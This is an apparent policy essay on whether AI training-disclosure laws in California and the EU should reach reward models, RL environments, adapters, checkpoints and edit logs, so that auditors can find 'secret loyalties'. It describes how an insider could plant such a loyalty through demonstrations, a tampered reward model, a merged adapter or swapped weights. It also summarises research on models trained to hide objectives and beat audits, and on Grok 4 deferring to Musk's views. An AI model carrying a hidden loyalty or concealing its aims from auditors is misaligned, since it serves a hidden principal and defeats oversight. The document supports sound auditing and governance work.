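# Should AI training disclosure mandates cover the whole training pipeline?

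## What is in a training pipeline, and what would a wider mandate cover?

A large language model is a long list of numbers, its weights, which a developer adjusts over weeks or months of training until the model answers questions, writes code and operates software acceptably well. Laws that require developers to disclose how they train models mostly cover the training corpus, the stored data a model learns from, such as web pages or hand-written example answers. Developers also write training code, build scoring systems and practice tasks, save copies of the weights during training, and merge, patch and choose between versions before they release one. The term "pipeline artifact" covers all such material, other than the corpus, that shapes or records training.

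The training corpus is the right thing for a publisher to request if she wants to know whether a developer has copied her books. It is less clearly the right thing to request when the concern is that someone has given a model a hidden loyalty to a person, a company or a state, because such a loyalty might get into the model without appearing in the corpus. If it can, a right to see the corpus may not be enough, and lawmakers would need to decide which other materials developers should have to hand over, to whom, and on what terms.

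### What counts as a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, calls a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the "principal", and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party.

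Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same paper, distinguishes these loyalties by how wide a range of situations activates them and how much freedom the model has in acting on them. A coding model with a narrow loyalty might insert one particular flaw whenever it encounters a password, while a model with a broad loyalty might look for chances to help its principal in every conversation and choose its own means. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon points out that the attacker behind an ordinary backdoor chooses both the trigger and the response, whereas the attacker behind a broad loyalty chooses only the goal and leaves the rest to the model. An auditor then has no fixed trigger to look for, but does have a finite list of plausible principals.

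A developer could also state a model's loyalty openly. Many developers publish a model spec, which sets out how the model should behave, and a spec could in principle tell the model to favour the developer's interests. People could read that and object, and Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with such cases.

Accidental misalignment, in which a model picks up goals nobody chose as a by-product of training, is harder to separate from secret loyalties. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes whether someone put the motive there deliberately from whether the motive is loyalty to somebody. Both are true if an employee tampers with training data to make a model loyal to himself, and neither is true if a model develops a drive for self-preservation. Only the second is true if a badly designed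 reward leaves a model devoted to the chief executive though nobody intended it. Forethought counts only intentional loyalties as secret loyalties, while the definition in the position paper's abstract does not mention intent. The broader definition suits an auditor better, because she will not know how the tendency arose when she first finds it.

Kwon and colleagues cite one such ambiguous case from a deployed model. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on whom the model supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict, and it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". In another user's run, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".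 The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported the same behaviour on abortion and immigration, but not on the best type of mango.

Willison checked the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation, and found nothing in it about Musk. He guessed that the model could identify xAI as its developer and could also identify xAI's owner. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July. It said that when the model is asked what it thinks, it reasons that an AI has no opinions, but searches for what xAI or Musk has said "to align itself with the company" because it identifies itself as xAI's Grok 4. xAI rewrote the prompt and, as The Decoder noted, had also promised to fix the underlying model. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that on 17 July Grok 4 still had no system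 card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a model.

This probably wasn't a secret loyalty in the full sense, since the searches were visible in the model's displayed reasoning and nobody has produced evidence of intent. Outsiders could read the prompt, but the cause wasn't in it. It lay somewhere in training, and for that part they had only xAI's word. A list of the websites in Grok's corpus would probably not have helped them much either.

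### The stages of training and what each one leaves behind

Companies that keep their models closed describe training in general terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* mentions data filtering and reinforcement learning but does not explain how the company scores answers. The detailed public accounts come from groups that release nearly everything. Two of the fullest are *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI. Closed developers surely differ in the details, but they all seem to follow the same basic process.

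Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion more of carefully selected material in a follow-on stage that developers call mid-training. This work produces three artifacts: the training corpus; the training code, which prepares the data and determines how each batch changes the weights; and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Even at this stage, the corpus and the code are hard to separate. AI models wrote roughly 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data, and for the later stages the K2 team refers readers to programs that can regenerate the data.

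In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are questions paired with good answers. The demonstrations are part of the corpus. From this stage on, a developer also has reason to keep an edit log, a record of every change anyone makes to the model after pretraining, including who made it, when and why.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works differently, and a right to see the corpus covers only part of it. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. In the most common version, as *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes it, the developer collects human judgements about which of two answers is better and uses them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score the first model's answers. For tasks with a checkable result, an automatic verifier can replace the reward model.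 The task, tools and grader together make up an RL environment. The K2 team trained separate copies of its largest model in five domains, including search and tool use, with environments that included a search engine and a simulated user. Each attempt is called a rollout and consists of the text and actions the model produces on one try, which the developer may or may not save. The data stored before training is mostly prompts, and reading them does not reveal the scoring that the model learns from.

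These two stages often alternate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this part of training, describes how DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on the best outputs from that stage, and then more reinforcement learning. So a habit produced by a skewed grader could appear in the next fine-tuning dataset, in demonstrations that look ordinary.

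Developers can also change a model by adding to its weights or combining them with another model's. An adapter is a small set of added weights that alters the model's behaviour, and the developer can keep it separate or merge it into the model. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a system that keeps training an adapter and periodically merges it into the base model, so the released weights no longer contain it as a separate part. Developers can merge whole models too, as the K2 team did when it combined its five specialists into one model in a few minutes. *ACLArena* (2026) describes Rio 3.5 Open, which the Rio de Janeiro city government made by merging two existing models from other organisations and then training the result against a stronger one. Anything Rio inherited from the two merged models came in as weights, so a list of Rio's own datasets would not show it. The same is true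 of anything inherited from a borrowed base model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) documents eight stages of later training, each starting from the previous checkpoint, but they all build on a base model that another developer pretrained.

Last, the developer chooses which checkpoint to release. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran the mid-training stage twice in parallel, then merged and tested the results before settling on a final checkpoint. For fine-tuning they tried four learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. After the first release they continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and released that as well. The choice leaves no record of its own unless the developer enters it in the edit log, with the candidates and the reasons.

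The K2-Horizon release comprises 380 checkpoints, 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release, with checkpoints from every major stage. These releases suggest that keeping such records is feasible, at least for organisations that want to. Even so, the K2 team has no logged duration for one reinforcement-learning stage of its smallest model, which entered the timeline as a finished checkpoint.

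Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, regard poisoned data, in pretraining or afterwards, as the main way to compromise a model, and rate other routes lower because they are easier to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that monitoring the dataset reliably picked out poisoned samples. So the corpus is a sensible place to start. But Banerjee and Aarne rank tampering with weights low because sudden damage stands out against the developer's saved checkpoints and loss curves, the running record of training error. Those are pipeline artifacts, which an outside auditor with a right to the corpus alone would not have. Their examples of tampering are also crude, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. They do worry about a swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts its weights in place of the real ones. The corpus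 could then contain no poisoned data and have nothing to do with the model on sale.

### Four things a mandate can require

A mandate can require a developer to keep a record, publish it, open it to confidential inspection or place it in escrow. People debating "disclosure" tend not to distinguish these requirements, though they impose very different burdens.

Record-keeping requires the developer only to create the artifact and preserve it for some period, without having to show it to anyone outside. The other duties depend on this one, because no later order can recover a checkpoint that the developer never saved. Publication lets anyone read the material. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Claude Opus 5, shows how little a published document may contain. It gives broad categories of data and size ranges, but covers reinforcement learning only by mentioning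 the "prompts and preference data" used for it, and doesn't describe reward models or environments. Under confidential inspection, auditors designated by law or by the parties examine the artifacts but may not disclose what they see. Under escrow, the developer deposits a copy with a third party, who releases it only under conditions set in advance, such as a court order.

The usefulness of each duty depends partly on who the culprit is. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists outside hackers, employees, misaligned AI systems and combinations of them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a secret loyalty as something concealed from the developer as well. A developer deceived in this way is a victim and wants well-kept logs, so a duty to keep records may be most of what is needed. That duty helps much less if the culprit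 is a senior executive, who, as Banerjee and Aarne note, can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. In that case, it matters a great deal whether a copy of the records is kept where the executive can't reach it.

Brackwater, a company invented to illustrate the choices, sells its only model, Brackwater-1, to banks and government departments. The company holds the training corpus and six pipeline artifacts. The quantities are made up, though the number of checkpoints is close to that of the largest K2-Horizon model.

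| Artifact | What Brackwater holds |
|---|---|
| Training corpus | 12 trillion tokens of text, plus demonstrations and human comparisons of answers |
| Training code | 14 repositories, with their history of changes |
| Reward model | One, which scores answers for helpfulness and tone |
| RL environments | 40, each with its grader and a sample of rollouts |
| Adapters | Three, two of them now part of the main weights |
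| Intermediate checkpoints | 70, from the start of pretraining to the release |
| Edit log | About 200 entries, which the engineers write themselves |

Suppose an engineer at Brackwater wants the model to favour Orsel Holdings, an investor that is also fictional. He could add demonstrations that flatter Orsel to the corpus. He could instead adjust the reward model so that answers convenient to Orsel score slightly higher. Or he could train an adapter on his own machine, using data that Brackwater has never stored, and merge it into the release candidate. An auditor with a right to the corpus could read the demonstrations, but she would not have the reward model, the adapter, or a log in which to look for the merge.

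## What must developers disclose about training today?

California and the European Union both require developers to publish information about the data they used to train their models. EU regulators can privately request much more, but it is unclear how much of the rest of the training pipeline that power covers.

### California's dataset summary

California passed AB 2013 in 2024, and its duty to publish took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the text of the law, which applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California. The developer must post documentation about its training data online, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve items. It must name the sources or owners of the datasets, explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, describe the types of data points, and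 give their number, which can be a general range. It must state whether the datasets include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information, or aggregate consumer information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. It must also state when it collected the data, when it first used them, whether it cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic data.

AB 2013's definition of training includes fine-tuning as well as pretraining, so demonstrations count as training data, and a developer must post documentation again before releasing a substantially modified version. But every required disclosure is about datasets. The human comparisons used to train a reward model are arguably training data, though the reward model itself is not. It is unclear whether the law covers rollouts, such as a coding model's attempts at a task. The model learns from them, but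 they don't fit the law's definition of synthetic data generation well. The law defines it as making artificial data that share some statistical characteristics of "seed data".

AB 2013 might not apply to Brackwater, the fictional company whose engineer wants its model to favour Orsel Holdings, because the law covers systems meant for members of the public and Brackwater sells to banks and government departments. If a bank offered Brackwater-1 to its customers and Brackwater decided to comply, the company's disclosure would describe the demonstrations favouring Orsel only as human-written examples. It would omit the adjusted reward model, and it would also omit the adapter, since Brackwater never stored the data behind it. The law also exempts models developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal entity, which are presumably among the models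 a hostile state would most like to influence.

The summary is vague partly because opponents of the bill wanted it that way. According to Shen, Liu and colleagues' *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), an early draft would have required "a description" of the datasets, but legislators reduced this to a high-level summary after critics objected that the bill was technically doubtful and protected trade secrets poorly. Later amendments allowed ranges instead of exact figures. The final law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025).

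### What the EU makes developers write down

The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act specifies who may see which information about these models.

Article 53(1)(d) requires developers to give the public "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", written to a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Companies that build products on a model get somewhat more. Under the European Commission's *Annex 12*, the developer must disclose to them the type and provenance of its training data and how it curated the data. A bank that built a customer service tool on Brackwater-1 would be entitled to this information.

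The authorities get a fuller account, which covers more than the data. Annex XI, in the version in *AI Act Documents*, requires the developer to document the training process, including its methods, its key design choices and the reasons for them. In the May 2024 text hosted by Better Regulation (2024), the same item covers "what the model is designed to optimise for". That phrase is the closest that either AB 2013 or the AI Act comes to mentioning a reward model. But the developer only has to provide a description, and Brackwater would write that its reward model scores answers for helpfulness and tone. If the engineer had tampered with the reward model, that description could be wrong even if Brackwater wrote it in good faith.

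Article 91 of the act lets the Commission request this documentation and any additional information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying with the act (SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer faces a fine if it ignores the request or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. An edit log might count as additional information, but the Commission can request it only to assess compliance, so Brackwater could ask which of its legal duties the log is relevant to.

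### What the Commission can inspect

Article 92 also lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluation of a model. It can do so when the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient for judging compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to request access to the model through an API, the interface through which outside software queries a model, or through other technical means, "including source code". The text doesn't specify whether this means the code that trained the model or the code that runs it.

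In July 2026 the European Commission filled in some of the details with its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Article 2 lists model weights, source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone interacts with it. Nearly all of these concern the finished model as it runs. Only source code might reveal anything about training, and the list does not mention the training corpus, reward models, RL environments, intermediate checkpoints or edit logs.

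However, the same paragraph allows the Commission to demand "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". At Brackwater an engineer can open the reward model, load any of the 70 checkpoints and read the edit log, so on a generous reading an evaluator could too. But the regulation refers to access to the elements of the model concerned, and a company's lawyers could argue that a reward model is a separate model and that a log is not an element of any model. The text alone doesn't settle which reading is right. Neither Article 92 nor Article 2 requires developers to keep checkpoints or logs in case the Commission wants them, so even on the generous reading an evaluator could see only what still exists.

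Two other provisions would suit a loyalty audit. Developers may not attach technical constraints that materially impede an evaluation. The Commission may also require a developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent that this protects the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. An insider who had planted a loyalty could otherwise see in the logs which principals the evaluators were testing for.

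Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine developers. It can also order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an apparent infringement of the act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the act covers. The public summaries have come under scrutiny first. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a page by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group that tracks the summaries, cites a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied.

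### The frontier safety laws

Several newer laws regulate the most capable models directly, but they focus on dangerous capabilities and serious incidents. One is California's SB 53, which Kodama and Chen (2026) summarise in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies. It applies to developers who have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, or pay up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks and works with third parties. Kodama and Chen list no duty to keep training records, show them to anyone or undergo an audit.

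One requirement in SB 53 is relevant to secret loyalties. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders as well as outsiders, which includes an engineer merging his own adapter into a release candidate. If Brackwater were large enough, it would have to publish and follow its approach to preventing such a merge, but it would not have to show anyone a list of the merges that took place.

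The catastrophic risks listed in SB 53 do not clearly cover secret loyalties. They include autonomous cyberattacks, AI systems that evade the control of their developers or users, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that secretly served its developer's chief executive might do none of these things, or might only count as evading its users' control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports, within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Kodama and Chen consider it otherwise quite similar to SB 53.

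The closest thing to a required audit is in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, and Meta has declined. Signatories should generally bring in independent external evaluators for a new frontier model, unless it counts as safer than an earlier model or similarly safe. The evaluators should get adequate access, and the code recommends at least twenty business days with the model before release. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, that access may include the model's internal activations and a version with minimal guardrails. The documentation may include the model spec, the system prompt, earlier test results and the training data, which is the only training material the code names.

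### Which artifacts the laws reach

The table compares AB 2013 with both parts of the EU regime: the documents a developer must prepare and the access the Commission can demand. "Unclear" means the EU's access rules do not name the artifact, but employee-level access might include it.

| Artifact | AB 2013 | EU: documents | EU: access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | Public, as a summary | Public, as a summary | Unclear |
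| Training code | Not required | Regulator only, as a description of methods | On request, if "source code" includes it |
| Reward model | Not required | Regulator only, as a description of what the model optimises for | Unclear |
| RL environments | Not required | Regulator only, as part of the description of methods | Unclear |
| Adapters | Not required | Not required | Unclear, though merged adapters come with the weights |
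| Intermediate checkpoints | Not required | Not required | Unclear |
| Edit log | Not required | Not required | Unclear |

A wider mandate would therefore change more in California than in the EU. In the EU, much of the work would be changing the answers in the last column to a definite yes and requiring developers to keep the material.

### How well the data duties work

If developers barely comply with duties to describe their data, adding more duties might only produce longer vague documents, and the record so far is poor. AIAL found 80 public summaries of training data under the AI Act and has graded 64 of them for transparency and usefulness. Only six got an A or A+ for transparency, all from smaller European developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. For usefulness, 27 got a D+ or worse, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's summary for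 its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. AIAL also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it could not find one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, though it calls that list preliminary.

AIAL treats the summaries as a way to create transparency and help people enforce their rights. Its grades do not measure how much a summary would help someone looking for a hidden loyalty. An A+ summary that accurately listed every source would still leave out the reward model.

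Compliance with AB 2013 looks similar. Shen and colleagues found that Google had posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and that OpenAI had posted a short document of general descriptions. Anthropic's document was the most detailed and tried to address every item the law requires, but the researchers judged none of the three specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. xAI has sued to block the law.

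The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public, whether or not a law requires it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The two figures aren't directly comparable, although people often cite the drop as a collapse in transparency. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new in 2025 and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. They also scored companies they hadn't covered before, including xAI, which got 14. In 2024, every company in the index submitted its own report, often with information it had never published. In 2025, six of the thirteen submitted nothing, so the researchers searched for what was public.

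Some of the decline is probably real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, drops that new questions alone seem unlikely to explain.

In the index's detailed scores, companies did worst on the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. They earned 15% of the available points there, and eight of the thirteen earned none. Only IBM released code that lets outsiders train and run its model. About half the companies disclosed their training stages and the goal of each, fewer than in earlier years. All thirteen published a change log, which lists for customers what is different in a new version but need not record who altered the weights. None of the 100 indicators covers reward models, RL environments or intermediate checkpoints, so the index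 doesn't measure openness about those. IBM's total of 95 suggests that a company can publish most of the information the index covers and stay in business.

### Would more artifacts close the gaps?

Shen and colleagues attribute the weakness of data transparency laws to three gaps. Adding pipeline artifacts would affect each of them differently.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and the information it requires. For example, an author may want to know whether a developer trained on her book. Shen and colleagues call this membership access, and no current policy requires it. AB 2013 only requires developers to state whether their datasets contain any copyrighted material. The gap is larger for someone worried about a model's loyalties, because even full access to the training data would leave out part of what shaped the model. Shen and colleagues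 make a similar point about bias. A developer can correct for an unrepresentative dataset by designing the algorithm to give some examples more weight during training, and they say no transparency requirement covers algorithm design. They conclude that a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model.

Adding artifacts would narrow this gap, provided the law states what they are for. The Assembly committee that backed AB 2013 wanted Californians to be able to make informed purchases, and the law wasn't designed to find secret loyalties. If legislators added "reward models" to its twelve items without stating their purpose, Brackwater would post a sentence about helpfulness and tone, which would not help a loyalty audit.

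AB 2013 requires disclosures but gives no agency the job of checking them. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to run through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure itself, and they could not collect penalties. By comparison, fines for breaking the AI Act's transparency provisions can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An honest summary may also give copyright holders evidence, so a developer may reasonably prefer to break the weaker California law.

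Food labelling, which advocates of AI "nutrition labels" often cite as a model, shows that disclosures can be inaccurate and weakly enforced. In 1994 American regulators sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. They later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Food agencies employ many scientists, but Shen and colleagues doubt that the agencies likely to handle AI disclosures have the expertise to check them.

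If developers only had to post descriptions, covering more artifacts would probably widen this gap, because there would be more claims and nobody new to test them. Confidential inspection could narrow it. Most of what AB 2013 requires is too general to check by querying a model, but Shen and colleagues suggest that regulators could verify claims about data processing by reading the processing code. An inspector who had Brackwater's training code could see which files it loads and compare them with the company's summary, which would help her enforce the existing data duty.

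The outcome gap, which the paper also calls the impact gap, is the gap between disclosing information and changing what companies do. Disclosure changes company behavior only if readers understand the information and have alternatives, and companies respond as lawmakers hoped. American home buyers receive 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and do not stop predatory lending. After the United States required labels for sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient because over-reporting it was less risky than omitting it. A developer under a wider mandate could similarly overwhelm auditors with routine log entries.

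Publishing artifacts would widen this gap, because few customers can read an RL environment and those who can have little reason to. But a loyalty audit needs only a few specialists and an authority that will act on their findings. The EU has such an authority, though it could act only if a hidden loyalty breached the act. Under AB 2013, developers disclose only to the public.

Customers could also respond more strongly to news of a secret loyalty than they do to news about data. Shen and colleagues note that developers tend to train on as much of the internet as they can, so a customer who objects to scraped text may find no good model trained without it. A secret loyalty would probably be limited to one model and those derived from it, so a bank that learned that Brackwater-1 favoured Orsel could buy from another developer.

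## How much do training data and the finished model reveal about a hidden loyalty?

A bank can only leave Brackwater over a loyalty to Orsel if somebody finds the loyalty first. An auditor might already have the training corpus and the finished model. If those were enough to find it, there would be little reason to make Brackwater hand over anything else. Researchers have tested this by planting hidden behaviours in models and having people or AI agents look for them. Auditors with both the data and the model did well in the best-known test, but those with only the model have mostly struggled.

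### An audit with both the data and the model

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a game that Anthropic ran to practise this kind of audit. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. It got these beliefs from invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model to hide why it behaved this way. The objective served no principal, so it wasn't a secret loyalty, but it posed a similar problem for an auditor.

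Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The last column shows how many hours each team worked before discovering that the model had learned about the invented biases.

| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Examined the model's internal activity | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Examined internal activity and prefilled the model's answers | 31 |
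| 3 | Weights and data, but without one interpretability tool | Prefilled answers, then searched the data for keywords | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Did not find it | 70 or more |

Team 1 succeeded because one researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. The researcher fed the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which features became active. One of these features responded most strongly to training passages about reward-model biases.

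Team 3 was not allowed to use that tool. Instead, it wrote the opening words of the model's answer, phrased as a private note about what not to mention, and let the model continue. The continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for. The team reached the answer slightly earlier by luck, because a rollout and one of the invented documents both mentioned a "Carlos Mendoza".

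All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 items in the pretraining data they received. Team 4, whose researchers came from outside Anthropic, identified less than 15% of the related behaviours.

In its summary of *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic calls access to the training data crucial but advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. No team had the data without the model, and none had the weights without the data, so the game can't measure what either contributes alone. Team 4 had neither the data nor the weights. Team 3 came closest to testing the data alone, since in practice it never used the weights, but it got its search terms by querying the model.

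After the game, Marks and colleagues searched the data without the model, using semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. When they used Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th. So the data alone could have been enough for an auditor who thought of a good query, although the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Most searches for pairs of keywords describing a particular bias failed.

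The game was probably easier than a real loyalty audit. The invented documents stated the crucial information outright, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with data. Those teams also received about 10,000 high-scoring rollouts, which auditors might not get under a right to see the stored corpus.

### The finished model on its own

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger tested an actual but narrow loyalty. They trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage political violence and other extreme acts when a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit a particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations designed to activate the loyalty, and in at most 1 in 100 conversations about a different politician.

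The auditors worked at five levels of knowledge:

1. They knew only that models can have hidden objectives.
2. They also knew that models can have secret loyalties.
3. They also knew what kind of situation activated this loyalty.
4. They knew the principal, but not the activating situation.
5. They knew both.

Lamerton and Roger report results for five static black-box techniques, such as direct questions and prefilled answers, at each of the first four levels, with 30 answers for each combination of technique and model. After they checked the flagged answers by hand, the detection rate at the first three levels was 0% for every technique and model. At the fourth level, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers from the three main models, and no other technique did better than 17%. Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations, also couldn't reliably distinguish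 the loyal models from unmodified ones at the first three levels.

Zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, but the auditors were unlikely to get zero for every technique and model through bad luck alone. The loyalty was also very narrow. Even at the fifth level, it appeared in only 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations with the three main models. The unmodified version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor needs a clean model for comparison to judge suspicious answers.

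An auditor of Brackwater-1 could work through a list of plausible principals, such as its investors and executives. But she would have to test each one in every situation that might plausibly activate the loyalty, and Lamerton and Roger think a brute-force search of even a moderately broad set would take too many resources.

Those were all black-box tests. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) also tried white-box tools in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They had an AI agent investigate each model without access to its training data. The agent could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

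With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool had a second AI model write many different opening passages, which the model under investigation continued as plain text rather than as a conversation. Two similar tools also raised the success rate above 50%. When the agent had to write the openings itself, these techniques did no better than chat.

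White-box tools helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger kind, they did slightly worse than chat. The hardest models had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. Average success on those was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A model with a carefully hidden loyalty would probably resemble this group more than the easy one.

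Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool, as with plain text completion, which it ignored in two thirds of the investigations where it was available. Other tools misled the agent. One altered the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest, but those answers often included admissions of faults the model didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

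The agent had trouble turning even accurate evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that worked only for the given test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Human auditors who received a reward model or RL environments could have the same difficulty if they didn't know what to look for. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help using their tools.

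One of the 14 behaviours was fairly close to a loyalty. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. Once the agent had a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with weaker training against confessing. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated people from different companies. The same method might work on Brackwater-1 if its engineer had used demonstrations in which the users worked for Orsel.

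### What a reader can miss in the data

The results for data are more encouraging. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture on a five-point scale of concern, then counted how many of the conversations with the top rating were poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations with the top rating | Number of these that were poisoned | Precision |
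|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, which seems right if false alarms take little work to check. But the counts are tiny, and the monitor probably missed many poisoned conversations. On average, samples of 100 from these mixtures would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave the top rating to roughly a third to a half of them.

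The poisoned text was also common and easy to recognize. In Anthropic's game, by contrast, the invented documents were 0.01% of the pretraining data, so a random sample of 100 would include one about 1% of the time. An auditor would have to run the monitor over most of the corpus. Text that encourages political violence is much easier to flag than a demonstration that is slightly too favorable to an investor.

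Even a complete review of training data could miss the source of a trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pick up a trait from unrelated text. In one experiment, they gave a "teacher" model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also became fond of owls. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), reports that broad misalignment can spread in the same way. According to Nature Asia, the researchers say that the mechanism remains unclear and that the traits they chose were simple.

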